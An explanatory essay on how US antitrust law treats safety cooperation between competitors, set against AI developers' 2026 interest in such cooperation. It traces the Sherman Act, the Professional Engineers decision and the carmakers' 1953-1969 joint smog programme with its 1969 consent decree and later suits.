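# Legally sanctioned cooperation between competitors on safety: the precedents and what they suggest for AI developers

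## How competition law treats agreements between rivals

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids most agreements between rival firms about what to make, when to sell it or what to charge. Governments have sometimes relaxed that ban for cooperation that promised safer products or quicker research. American carmakers pooled their work on smog controls from 1953, with official encouragement, until the Justice Department sued them. In 1984 Congress reduced the legal risk of joint research for all industries. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, firms can join government-approved agreements, most of which concern the supply of goods. Airlines and nuclear operators share reports of accidents and near misses. In 2026 companies that train the most capable AI models sought legal protection for their own cooperation on safety.

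Whether allowing competitors to cooperate on safety makes safety work faster or slower is an open question. The evidence comes from arrangements with different purposes, so applying a finding about one to another requires an argument. Most of these arrangements face the same legal obstacle, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which the US Congress passed in 1890.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The current text, *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty* in the U.S. Code, makes a violation a felony. A corporation faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. Taken literally, the section would outlaw all contracts, since every contract restrains the people who sign it. Courts have therefore long read it as banning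 only unreasonable restraints.

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that decides alone to hold back a product does not violate it. Nicholas Felstead, a legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that rivals who merely watch each other and end up behaving alike do not violate it either.

A court usually judges an agreement between rivals by one of two standards. Some agreements are per se illegal, meaning the court condemns them without examining their reasons or effects. Price fixing is the standard example, and agreements to divide customers or territories or to limit output are usually treated the same way. Courts judge nearly all other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. This inquiry is slow and depends heavily on the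 facts, and most American antitrust cases go through it. Courts use a shorter version, the "quick look", when an agreement's harm would be obvious to anyone with a basic understanding of economics.

Limiting output has the same effect as fixing prices, because if the only sellers of a product agree to make less of it, buyers bid up what remains. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football on television, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn both without further inquiry because the probability of harm to competition "is so high". Felstead counts limits on the development and availability of products as output limits, along with limits on the number of units. If two firms agree to postpone a product until they have tested it properly, and a court classes the postponement as an output limit, the court will not consider whether the tests were needed.

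The football case was one exception. A sports league cannot exist unless the teams agree on the size of the field and the number of players, so the Court applied the rule of reason. It still struck down the association's limits on televised games.

The number of possible plaintiffs adds to the risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under state antitrust law. Customers and competitors can also sue, and they bring most of the cases. A private plaintiff who wins collects treble damages, three times the proven loss, so an agreement that cost customers $40 million exposes the firms to a judgment of $120 million. Customers who have each lost a little can sue together in a class action.

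A friendly administration in Washington therefore offers limited comfort. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that federal enforcement choices do not bind the states, and that a company's chief lawyer may prefer to avoid years of litigation even over an agreement that would probably survive. He also points out that a serious safety pact would need written commitments, duties to notify the others, inspections and penalties for defectors in order to hold, and that these are also what a plaintiff needs to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

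### Public safety as a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978, text on Justia), the Supreme Court largely stopped firms from using safety to defend agreements between rivals under the rule of reason. The Society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. Its code of ethics barred them from giving prospective clients price information that would let the clients compare engineers before choosing one. If a client insisted, the engineer had to withdraw. Clients were supposed to choose an engineer on background and reputation, negotiate a fee with that engineer, and turn to another only if the talks failed. The government sued in 1972.

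The Society admitted the essential facts but defended itself on grounds of public safety. It argued that designing a sound and economical structure takes expensive testing and calculation, and that an engineer who won a job by offering the lowest price would be tempted to skimp on both. Bidding would therefore lead to inferior work and endanger the public. The trial court ruled against the Society without deciding whether any of this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it did not need to decide.

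Justice Stevens, who wrote the opinion, explained that under the rule of reason a court considers only a restraint's effect on competition, not every reasonable argument in its favour. The Society's defence failed that test because a ban on bidding could protect quality only by keeping fees up. Stevens was willing to suppose that competition leads some suppliers to sell defective goods, but Congress had chosen competition as the national policy in the belief that safety and durability, as well as price, improve when buyers are free to choose. He called the Society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He wrote that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act, since cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts all cause serious harm when badly made.

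The opinion leaves room for safety. A buyer may decide for itself that quality matters more than a low price, and an engineer may decline to quote until he understands the job. In a footnote, Stevens noted that courts had upheld marketing restraints that had no anticompetitive effect and served mainly to protect the public or to shield the seller from liability. The Society could also ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. An industry that believes competition itself is the danger can ask Congress for an exemption.

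This suggests roughly how competition law treats cooperation on safety. Firms that exchange test methods or accident reports are not, on the face of it, agreeing to compete less, so they have little need for a safety defence. Firms that agree to hold a product back do need one, because their agreement improves safety by reducing rivalry, and the Court refused to consider that form of argument. Joint technical standards fall somewhere between, depending on whether they shut anyone out or slow anyone down.

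It is less certain how firmly the case binds later courts. Only five of the eight justices who took part joined the discussion of the rule of reason. Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist agreed with the result because they thought the ban on bidding was "grossly overbroad", but they would have left open whether a profession's rules might ever be justified by benefits other than more competition. Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry, though he allows that they might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. The antitrust experts whose anonymous replies make up the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also differed. One held that the 1978 decision arguably bars agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all.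 Another thought the rule of reason could handle "legitimate cooperation". Both may be right if legitimate cooperation means cooperation that leaves rivalry intact.

### Five forms of permission

Firms that want more assurance than the case law offers have to get it from the government, and it comes in several strengths.

Agency guidelines offer the weakest protection. The Justice Department and the FTC publish them to explain how they will judge a type of conduct. Their 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors included "safety zones", a safe harbour for ventures unlikely to harm competition. Guidelines govern only how the agencies use their discretion, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, although a judge in a private or state case may find them persuasive. The agencies can also withdraw them, as they did with the 2000 guidelines in December 2024. In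 February 2026 the FTC announced a joint inquiry into a replacement, and the law firm Pillsbury reported that the agencies had extended the comment period to 21 May.

A business review letter is more specific than guidelines. Firms describe a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues advisory opinions that serve a similar purpose. Firms have to disclose their plan to the enforcer to get an answer, and the letter, like guidelines, does not bind states or private plaintiffs.

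Congress can go further and reduce firms' liability. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, later extended to cover production, requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the government also face actual rather than treble damages. As a statute, the Act binds courts no matter who sues. It does not make a venture lawful, however, and Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that it expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. The Act would therefore not protect an agreement to delay a product.

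Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives firms stronger protection, a defence against antitrust claims by private plaintiffs as well as federal enforcers. Congress created the defence, and the executive branch decides which agreements qualify. Firms can use it if they sign a government-approved voluntary agreement and follow the plan of action for carrying it out. The defence covers only what they do within the agreement, which gives officials continuing influence over them.

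The strongest legal protection for cooperation between rivals is an antitrust exemption, a statute that prevents both enforcers and private plaintiffs from bringing antitrust claims over stated conduct. Only Congress can create an exemption, though agencies can interpret existing ones. In *Professional Engineers*, Justice Stevens listed exemptions for farm cooperatives, insurance, the bureaus through which railways and truckers set rates, and joint operating agreements between newspapers. None of these was about safety. A closer example is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which firms do not violate the antitrust laws by exchanging technical signs of an attack, or defences against one, for cybersecurity purposes.

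The stronger forms give firms more certainty but are harder to undo. One of the Chamber's experts therefore preferred guidance to an exemption, fearing that Congress would enact rules that technology soon made obsolete. Firms about to spend years on a joint programme might see the flexibility of guidance as a defect.

A legal duty is different from all of these. If a statute orders every firm to stop selling a product until it meets a standard, the firms that obey are not conspiring and need no permission.

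### What cooperation does to the incentive to make things safer

The law on these agreements rests on an economic judgment about what rivals do when they stop competing, and in safety research cooperation could either help or hinder progress. Under the European Union's rules on joint research, quoted in Felstead's 2025 paper, cooperation is considered most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. It also keeps each firm from waiting for the others to pay for the research. The guidelines that the American agencies withdrew in 2024 also included a warning that a collaboration may reduce the partners' ability or incentive to compete independently. In safety research, the incentive would weaken because a firm would no longer have to fear a rival releasing a safer product first.

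Suppose two firms make all the gas heaters in a country, and either could spend $10 million to develop a device that shuts off a leaking heater. Buyers will pay extra for the device and a rival can copy it at once, so each firm would earn an extra $6 million from it, whichever one developed it. A firm that develops it alone loses $4 million while its rival gains $6 million, so both wait and the device is never made. If they split the cost, each spends $5 million to earn $6 million, and the device goes on sale. Economists use the term "spillover" for the benefit a rival gets without paying, and have built formal models of it.

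The incentives change if buyers choose a safer heater at equal prices but will not pay extra for it, and if copying the device takes years. A firm that has the device alone takes $12 million of profit from the other, a net gain of $2 million after the $10 million cost of development. If both have it, neither gains customers and each loses $10 million. Each firm will still develop it, because being left without it costs $12 million, which is worse than either outcome of going ahead. The public gets two safety devices, but both firms would be better off if neither had started. An agreement to share all results and release the device together lets them avoid developing it, because neither can then win customers by finishing first. Even at half the cost, the joint project would lose them $5 million each, so they have every reason to let it stall.

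The same agreement would have produced the device in the first case and kept it off the market in the second. An outsider would have trouble telling the two cases apart, because the firms know better than anyone how easily the device can be copied and what buyers will pay. A contract that only splits the cost of a joint project would be enough to get the device built when copying is easy, and when copying is hard it leaves each firm free to go ahead alone, so its rivals still face the threat that it will. The danger comes from further promises to hand over whatever a firm discovers by itself or to wait until everyone is ready. The Justice Department accused the carmakers of making promises of that sort about smog controls.

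## The automakers' joint smog programme, 1953 to 1969

American carmakers began to cooperate on smog because of Los Angeles. In July 1943 a dark, acrid haze covered the city centre, and people at first mistook it for a Japanese gas attack. Similar episodes became more frequent, especially in summer. A 1947 California law let counties control pollution from factories and incinerators but not cars, and the smog persisted. *Before the Muskie Act*, a chronology on the car-history website Ate Up With Motor, traces how attention then turned to traffic.

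Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, worked out how smog forms between 1950 and 1952. Hydrocarbons from unburned fuel react in sunlight with oxides of nitrogen to form ozone and a brownish haze. Car engines emit both ingredients. The Stanford Research Institute, which an oil industry committee had hired to study smog, attacked his account at first. In January 1955 the institute's own scientists reported, after measuring exhaust on the road, that cars were the largest single source of hydrocarbons in the Los Angeles air. They proposed devices that would cut those emissions by at least 60 per cent. The nonprofit Air Pollution Foundation (1961) regarded vehicle exhaust as the only remaining cause of the city's smog.

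Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, began writing to the heads of the car companies in February 1953. Ford replied that exhaust gases dispersed quickly and posed no problem, according to The Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy*, a popular history of the case. John Campbell of General Motors (GM) replied that no other city had complained, so something besides exhaust might be contributing. That December the Automobile Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, set up a subcommittee on exhaust, chaired by Campbell. Its members visited Los Angeles in January 1954, and two Chrysler engineers wrote that the trip had made them "believers".

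### What the carmakers agreed to share

In 1954 Charles Chayne, GM's vice-president for engineering, said the companies would "set aside for a time our concern about the immediate advantages of competitive action" and put the whole industry's staff and laboratories to work on smog. *Science, Skullduggery, and Bad Faith* quotes him in its history of one of the devices in the case, published by Ate Up With Motor.

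Some of the joint work helped regulators. A panel of the association surveyed Los Angeles traffic and in 1957 published a standard eleven-step driving test that imitated it. The Coordinating Research Council measured the exhaust of 293 cars, most of them over a version of the same test. When California's health department set its first exhaust standards in December 1959, it used those measurements to estimate what an uncontrolled car emitted and modelled its own test on the association's. The standards called for cuts of 80 per cent in hydrocarbons and 60 per cent in carbon monoxide.

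The companies formalised their cooperation on 1 July 1955 with a cross-licensing agreement, which let each signatory use the others' patents on smog devices without paying royalties. Eleven members of the association signed it, including GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors, Studebaker and Mack Trucks, along with three outside firms. Judge Manuel Real (1973) quoted the contract in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, his ruling on later suits by states and cities. Each party promised to give the others "all technical data and other information" about the licensed devices, and the association's subcommittee directed the exchange.

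Real thought this contract was lawful in itself, citing a 1931 Supreme Court decision. The related promises were more doubtful. He wrote that through the association's Engineering Advisory Committee, made up of their engineering vice-presidents, the companies agreed not to publish development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all of them consented. In 1957 Ford had told the press about its work on an exhaust-cleaning catalyst, and GM and Chrysler resented the publicity. On 10 January 1958 the committee affirmed that the industry should have "a single announcement and uniform adoption date" for any smog device.

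In the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), filed in the Supreme Court, fifteen states alleged that the carmakers also appraised outsiders' patents jointly, and that an outsider who licensed a patent to one carmaker had to give the others equally good terms. An inventor with a good device could normally get GM and Ford to bid against each other. Under the alleged rules, he would face a single buyer and could not offer any one company a head start at a higher price.

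### Why no firm gained by moving first

A driver who buys a cleaner car breathes the same air as everyone else, so few buyers would pay much extra for one. A carmaker could still profit from developing a smog device by charging rivals for the patent. While it alone had the device, it could also win favourable publicity and orders from customers with a reason to care about smog.

The agreements could turn that profit into a loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spends $10 million on a device, collects $6 million in royalties, and earns $8 million from extra sales in the year before rivals can match it. It ends up $4 million ahead. If it has to license the patent free, it loses the royalties and ends up $2 million behind. If it also has to wait and launch on the same day as everyone else, it loses the extra sales too and ends up $10 million behind.

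The agreements would also have protected companies that did nothing. As with the makers of gas heaters, a common date meant that companies did not have to fear losing customers to a faster rival. A company might not even want its own research to succeed, because once a device existed, regulators could order every company to fit it, including the one that had paid to develop it.

The promise of a common date did more to remove the incentive than the promise to share patents. A company that shares its patents but chooses its own launch date can still gain a lead while rivals prepare their factories. Free patents also speed up adoption once a device is ready, because nobody has to negotiate for it. TIME magazine noted in its January 1969 report on the government's suit that every manufacturer had used GM's crankcase device royalty-free from the 1963 models on.

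### How the programme became a conspiracy charge

In June 1964 S. Smith Griswold, who ran the county's smog control, publicly told a meeting of air pollution specialists that the agreement had apparently ensured that "no manufacturer would break ranks" and compete over smog controls. Ralph Nader, then a young lawyer starting out as a consumer advocate, told both Griswold and the Justice Department that this might violate antitrust law. In January 1965 the county's supervisors asked the US Attorney General to investigate.

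A federal grand jury in Los Angeles took evidence for eighteen months. The Justice Department filed a civil suit against GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the association on 10 January 1969, in the last days of the Johnson administration. The suit alleged that the defendants had violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by conspiring to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing smog equipment, and in buying other people's patents on it (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, C.D. Cal. 1970). The government sought an order to stop the conduct but no damages.

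Much of the public evidence about the carmakers' private discussions comes from an internal memorandum of 1968, in which Justice Department lawyers recommended criminal charges and quoted from the grand jury's material. Phillip Burton, a congressman from California, obtained a copy and put it in the Congressional Record on 18 May 1971. The quotations come from the companies' own papers, so they are strong evidence of what engineers and officials wrote. But prosecutors picked these fragments to support a case, and the companies never had to answer them at a trial.

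### The alleged delays

According to TIME, the government's suit included two charges with specific dates, one about crankcase devices and one about exhaust controls. The fifteen states that sued in August 1970 also alleged a second crankcase delay. Cities and other states also sued, and Real recorded some of the dates they claimed. The table compares the carmakers' promises with what they did. Each model year begins in the autumn of the previous calendar year.

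| Device | Date the industry gave | When carmakers fitted it | When plaintiffs said they could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crankcase ventilation, California | 1961 models (announced November 1959) | 1961 models | 1960 models |
| Crankcase ventilation, whole country | 1963 models (announced December 1961) | 1963 models | 1962 models; 1960 in some suits |
| Closed crankcase ventilation | None; the association opposed California's rule in December 1962 | 1964 in California, 1968 models elsewhere | 1961 models |
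| Exhaust controls, California | 1958 models for a first simple device; in March 1964, 1967 models for the state standard | 1966 models | 1966 models |

**Crankcase ventilation in California.** Some of the fuel mixture in an engine leaks past the pistons into the crankcase, the housing below them. Cars of the 1950s let this gas escape through a tube under the vehicle. A positive crankcase ventilation system pipes it back into the engine, which burns it. A student in Utah published tests of the idea in 1924, and the US Army was using it on trucks by 1942. The system cost about $10 a car.

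Ignorance, but not technical difficulty, can explain part of the carmakers' delay in adopting the crankcase device. A widely cited 1952 study had put crankcase gas at no more than 5 per cent of a car's emissions, and hardly anyone had checked the figure since. In 1959 GM researchers tested five cars and concluded that the crankcase gave off at least as much hydrocarbon as the exhaust. They took the result to the association's subcommittee in July. Plaintiffs said the device could have gone on 1960 models. Unless the companies already knew of the problem, that would have given them only a few months after the July meeting to install it.

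The industry announced in November 1959 that it would fit the device to all new cars sold in California, and it did so. Wallace Berry, American Motors' research director, wrote in a memorandum of 13 November that the announcement was timed to "possibly slow down any regulatory action on this matter" and to deter the governor from calling a special session of the legislature. California published its exhaust standards the next month anyway, and the special session met in the spring. The companies had together adopted a cheap device before any law required it, partly in the hope of avoiding an expensive one. GM put the crankcase's share of hydrocarbons at 40 per cent in January 1960, but sceptics outside the industry thought it might be as low as 10 to 15 per cent.

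**Crankcase ventilation in the rest of the country.** In August 1961 Abraham Ribicoff, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, gave the carmakers until January to agree to fit the ventilation device nationally by the 1964 model year, or he would ask Congress to compel them. TIME's *Autos* reported that in December they promised it for the 1963 models, a year earlier than he had asked.

The Justice Department maintained that the carmakers could have fitted the device on 1962 models and had agreed among themselves to wait. The states added that at least some companies had been willing to go ahead in 1962. The carmakers beat Ribicoff's deadline by a year, but they may still have acted a year later than necessary. If the states were right, the common date delayed the willing companies, and several million cars went on the road without a $10 device. Nobody has shown in court that any company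 was ready and held back. The carmakers did not stay fully united after the announcement. During the 1964 model year, Ford went back to the open tube on most cars bound for states that did not require the device.

**Closed crankcase systems.** The first devices were "open": they let gas escape under the bonnet when the engine produced more than the system could handle. Closed systems sent that excess to the engine as well. On 18 December 1962 California's Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board, which certified smog devices, adopted rules that in effect banned open systems. The association's representatives objected so strongly that they vowed to boycott the board's next meeting. The states alleged that there was also an agreement behind this public opposition, made in late 1962 and continuing into 1963, to delay the improvement. Other plaintiffs alleged delays of three years in California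 and seven in the rest of the country, the longest claimed in the litigation. The association's opposition is on record, but the evidence for an agreement not to fit the improved device is much weaker.

Exhaust was the largest source of emissions from cars. In 1956 and 1957 the carmakers gave Hahn their first date for controlling it, the 1958 model year, using a device that cut off fuel when the driver slowed down. County officials tested prototypes, found that they reduced hydrocarbons by less than 25 per cent and judged them not worth the cost. Ford gave up its catalyst in 1960 because it did not reduce carbon monoxide.

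That year California passed a law requiring carmakers to meet the exhaust standards one year after the state board had approved two suitable devices. A carmaker that submitted a good device therefore helped bring the requirement into force for itself and all its rivals. If the carmakers all held back, only devices from outsiders could bring it into force.

Chrysler came closest to breaking ranks. In March 1962 its engineers found they could meet the standards by using a leaner fuel mixture and changing the spark timing, without an added device. Chrysler lent prototypes to the county, and in May the association's engineering committee discussed "the problems that had arisen" as a result and reaffirmed the common date. Chrysler continued its work. California began to count engine changes as devices on 20 September 1963, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Resolutions Index*,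 and Chrysler applied for approval of its package the next month.

In January 1964 county officials declared that they would buy only Chryslers with the package for their fleet of 4,000 vehicles. Ford's president, Arjay Miller, complained that "Chrysler is playing us as suckers". A Ford executive met a Chrysler counterpart on 6 February and reported that Chrysler was looking for a way to "get back on a cooperative basis". Ford then began fitting exhaust controls to some of the cars it sold to county agencies. A single large customer had persuaded two carmakers to fit controls that the committee wanted to delay, so a company could make some profit by moving first, and the carmakers were giving up that profit by keeping to a common date.

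The other carmakers were still trying to delay the rule. On 17 January 1964 the engineering committee adopted the goal of putting off compliance with California's standards until the 1967 models. It knew that the board would probably soon approve two devices, which would bring the rule into force a year earlier. On 9 March William Sherman, the committee's secretary, wrote of "holding the line". He suggested that if the board approved two catalytic devices, the companies would probably have to say they had too little engineering time to fit them to 1966 models. Meanwhile, he advised everyone to avoid the subject for a month or two. The association publicly announced the 1967 goal the next day.

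On 17 June the board approved four devices, all from outside the car industry. Three were catalytic converters, from partnerships that included the chemical companies American Cyanamid, W. R. Grace and Universal Oil Products. The fourth was an afterburner from American Machine and Foundry. The approvals made the law apply to 1966 models. On 12 August GM, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors told the board that most of their 1966 cars for California would have exhaust controls of their own design. Chrysler would use its package, and the others would pump fresh air into the exhaust to burn off the remaining fuel.

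The Justice Department alleged that executives had lied when they called it "technologically impossible" to equip all 1966 models with controls, and that they relented only because outsiders had devices ready. The dates support the second claim better than the first, since the industry held its position from January until eight weeks after the approvals. But GM and Ford had reported progress on air pumps at an engineering meeting in March 1962, so their systems were neither secret nor new. The companies also left some 1966 models without controls, citing limits on tooling and supply.

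The attempt to hold off until 1967 failed, but the common date may have caused an earlier delay. If a second carmaker had followed Chrysler and sought approval in 1963, the board might have had two devices by the end of that year, and the rule could have applied to 1965 models. Nobody can know whether a second carmaker would have done so without the common date.

The outside firms had broken the deadlock but earned nothing from new cars, because the carmakers used their own systems. The state later effectively withdrew its approval of the outside devices. General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), which all the defendants filed together, includes a document on that withdrawal and a California commendation of the four carmakers for their part in the state's programme. According to TIME, the Justice Department also accused the carmakers of using the cross-licensing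 agreement to hold down what they paid outsiders for patents. In the later suits, however, the states and cities conceded that the carmakers had not conspired to keep outsiders from making or selling devices.

### The carmakers' defence

Lloyd Cutler, the association's lawyer, told the court in October 1969 that he knew of no earlier case in which anyone had sued an industry for sharing technology to deal with a public health danger. Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint effort the government said it wanted.

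The carmakers could point to official encouragement. TIME reported that the federal government had urged them to develop devices together, and Ribicoff's ultimatum of 1961 had asked the whole industry to agree on a date, so setting a common date was roughly what he had asked for. This encouragement does not easily cover the 1958 policy, which the engineering committee affirmed in private, or Sherman's advice to keep quiet while the state board decided. It also gave the companies no immunity under the Sherman Act.

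Much of the programme was also public. Its engineers published their traffic survey, and Griswold knew enough about the patent agreement to attack it in a 1964 speech. The states claimed that the companies had fraudulently concealed the conspiracy and that nobody could have discovered it before the government sued in 1969. That claim is hard to reconcile with Griswold's speech, although outsiders could not then have read the committee's papers.

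Exhaust emissions were technically difficult to control. According to a government explanation reprinted in the appendix of 1971, adding air to the fuel mixture burns up hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, but it produces more oxides of nitrogen until the mixture becomes so thin that the engine misfires and stalls. This trade-off was a serious obstacle to meeting the federal standards that the carmakers faced by 1971, which limited all three pollutants. It explains less about the years before 1966, because California's first standards did not limit oxides of nitrogen.

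Some of the carmakers kept competing in research, which also counts in their favour. Ford worked on a catalyst, GM and Ford on air pumps, and Chrysler on the engine itself. Chrysler held to its approach so firmly that Judge Real thought "cooperative" was a euphemism when applied to the programme. The carmakers seem to have competed more in research than on launch dates. This weakens the government's broadest charge, that they had eliminated all competition in research, but not its charge about launch dates. Real called the results of the joint effort "less than spectacular", but he said so in passing and did not compare them with an estimate of what separate efforts would have achieved.

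The grand jury disbanded without indicting anyone. Its foreman later said that it would have brought an indictment if the Justice Department had asked for one, but the department had a long-standing policy of reserving criminal cases for price fixing and similarly blatant offences. The civil suit ended in October 1969 in a consent decree, an agreed court order that settles a case without a finding of guilt. The carmakers refused to sign one that admitted liability. In the later suits, the states and cities chose not to try to prove any specific delay, and Real assumed, without deciding, that there had been an agreement to delay. No court ever ruled on whether the joint programme had delayed any device.

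## The 1969 consent decree and what followed

The Justice Department and the carmakers negotiated for eight months, so the talks must have begun almost as soon as the government sued in January 1969. They published the proposed settlement on 11 September. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California invited comments, heard objections on 28 October and entered the decree the next day.

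### What the decree forbade

The decree ordered the four companies and their association to stop certain conduct and required little else of them. They could no longer share confidential information about their emission controls or take joint positions before regulators on emission and safety standards. These are the two most notable bans in a summary published with a later order by Judge Jesse Curtis (1981) in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*.

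Sharing results and keeping to a common launch date had protected slower companies from a faster rival, and so had giving regulators joint answers. A company that answers on its own may tell regulators things its rivals would prefer to keep quiet. If Chrysler can meet a limit and Ford cannot, Chrysler gains when the regulator adopts that limit. When all four companies answer together, the regulator is likely to hear only what the slowest of them can accept.

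The decree also opened up the 1955 patent pool. Each carmaker had to license its pooled patents royalty-free to anyone who asked, under a clause that survives in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which replaced the original decree. The carmakers already had free use of the patents, so the clause mainly helped parts makers and other outsiders. It covered only patents issued or applied for before 29 October 1969, so carmakers could charge for later inventions, one of the rewards the pool had taken away.

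The 1982 text also required the association to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the technical reports that its members had prepared or exchanged in the programme's last two years. The list of reports is more than twenty pages long and gives a good idea of the companies' joint work by then. Much of that work concerned measurement, such as a procedure for measuring nitric oxide under California's 1970 rules, a plan for checking the industry's laboratories against the government's, and a survey of traffic and test cycles. But on 17 December 1968 American Motors, Chrysler, Ford and GM also each presented their emission controls for the 1970 models, which would not go on sale until the following autumn. Toyota, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Renault contributed papers too.

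Joint measurement had helped regulators since the 1950s. Exchanging next year's plans helps the public much less, since each company mostly learns how little it can do without falling behind. The ban on sharing confidential technology would have stopped companies from exchanging plans. If the ban also discouraged joint measurement, the decree did some harm, although the companies could still publish their methods.

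### Why cities and states objected

In his 1999 column *Smelly Business*, Ralph Nader complained that the companies had escaped without admitting guilt, paying fines or having to put more effort into research. There was no fine because the government brought a civil suit, and the Sherman Act imposes fines only after a criminal conviction. The lack of a research duty was a gap, because a company could obey the decree fully and do nothing about smog.

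Cities and states cared most about the missing admission because of its effect on suits for damages. The Clayton Act, the 1914 antitrust law that lets private parties sue, allows a plaintiff to use a judgment won by the government as initial proof of the violation, which the defendant must then rebut. A consent decree does not count as such a judgment, so a city that wanted damages would have to prove the whole conspiracy itself, largely from the carmakers' own files.

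Four states, New York City, two California counties, two pollution control districts, two Chicago aldermen and the American Civil Liberties Union were among those that asked to join the case. All but one of the petitioners wanted to claim treble damages. They hoped to block the settlement and force a trial, or at least to add what lawyers called an "asphalt clause", an admission of liability that would have served them as well as a verdict. The carmakers refused to sign such an admission.

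The court refused to let any of the petitioners intervene. It reasoned that letting them in would delay the case and harm the parties that had settled it, and that courts had consistently refused to let outsiders join a government antitrust suit to defeat a consent decree. The one concession to the objectors was that the Justice Department would keep the grand jury's transcript and evidence, which anyone claiming damages could subpoena by showing good cause. New York City appealed, and on 16 March 1970 the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the decree without a full opinion.

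The objectors mostly asked for money, which would not by itself have reduced car emissions. A trial might still have helped the public by testing the evidence that automakers had delayed pollution controls, but the government gave up that chance by settling.

### The suits for damages and repairs

Treble-damages suits were by then pending around the country. In April 1970 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation brought them together for pretrial proceedings in the court that had approved the decree (*In re Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Equip*, 1970). One group of plaintiffs, ten Chicago aldermen, sued on behalf of all the city's residents, according to a 1973 account by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

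Fifteen states had gone straight to the Supreme Court in August 1970. Their number grew to eighteen, and sixteen others filed a brief in support. The eighteen states asked the Court to order what the decree had not required, an "accelerated program of spending, research and development" to produce a fully effective device or a pollution-free engine. They also wanted the companies to fit pollution controls to every car they had made during the alleged conspiracy.

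Justice William Douglas (1972), in *Washington v. General Motors Corp*, agreed that the Court could hear the case but declined to do so. Federal trial courts could take it, and related suits were already under way in Los Angeles. Douglas added that remedies for air pollution have to fit local conditions. Measures adequate for San Francisco might fail in Phoenix, where the terrain and weather trap pollutants. This argument fits poorly with a request about new engines, since Congress had largely barred states from regulating new cars, as Douglas noted. It makes more sense for old cars, over which the states kept broad powers.

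Old cars became the centre of the litigation. In 1973 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the states could not collect damages on behalf of their citizens. The Clayton Act awards damages only for an injury to "business or property", and the court also required the injury to fall in the "target area", the part of the economy that the conspiracy affected, so breathing dirty air did not qualify. The states could still seek an injunction, and they asked the court to make the carmakers "retrofit" old cars with pollution controls, free or at a reduced charge. They also wanted refunds for owners who had already paid for the work. Other suggestions included computerised traffic control and help for public transport.

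Real dismissed 34 of these cases later that year. He reasoned that people suffered from smog because carmakers had competed so successfully at selling cars that produced it, and that nobody claimed the companies had conspired over car sales. In his view, the plaintiffs were trying to fit a public nuisance complaint into antitrust law. His reasoning overlooks their main claim, which was that a conspiracy had suppressed the competition that would have made the cars cleaner.

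The Ninth Circuit upheld Real's decision in June 1976, with a more careful argument. Judge Duniway wrote that an injunction in a private antitrust suit can end illegal conduct, deprive the violators of its benefits, or restore competition. A court cannot grant one that does none of these, however much good it might do. The plaintiffs had admitted that the alleged conduct ended with the decree and that the damage left to repair was environmental. The court rejected refunds for the simpler reason that they would pay for past losses, which made them a form of damages.

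The decree therefore helped to defeat the later suits, because ending the cooperation removed the only ground on which a court could have ordered a remedy that would also have cleaned the air.

Duniway thought it "most unlikely" that the carmakers had gained anything close to the cost of a retrofit programme. He reasoned that if they had fitted the devices on time, they would have passed the cost on to buyers, so by waiting they gained only the extra sales from slightly lower prices. On that view they had little motive for delay. But he left out the money they saved on engineering and their hope of putting off stricter rules, which the American Motors memorandum of 1959 gave as a reason for fitting the crankcase device early. The plaintiffs had not argued the point, so nobody produced figures.

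### How the decree ended

In 1981 the Reagan administration's Justice Department agreed with the carmakers not to renew the decree's restrictions, and the court approved the agreement on 3 August. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the Department had ignored the Antitrust Procedures and Penalties Act. That law requires the Department to invite public comment and to publish a competitive impact statement that explains the proposed change and discusses alternatives.

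Curtis let the Center join the case, although the court had turned away every outsider in 1969. The Center wanted to challenge how the Department had settled, not to win damages, and neither the Department nor the carmakers could be relied on to raise that challenge. On 17 November 1981 Curtis cancelled the August agreement and told the parties to follow the Act. According to the published summary, the companies also had to describe their contacts with federal officials about the change. Curtis did not say whether relaxing the decree was a good idea.

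The parties returned with a new text, which the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California entered on 19 November 1982. It kept the bans on conspiring to limit the development or sale of emission controls and on agreements between the companies that delayed installation or restrained "individual decisions as to installation dates".

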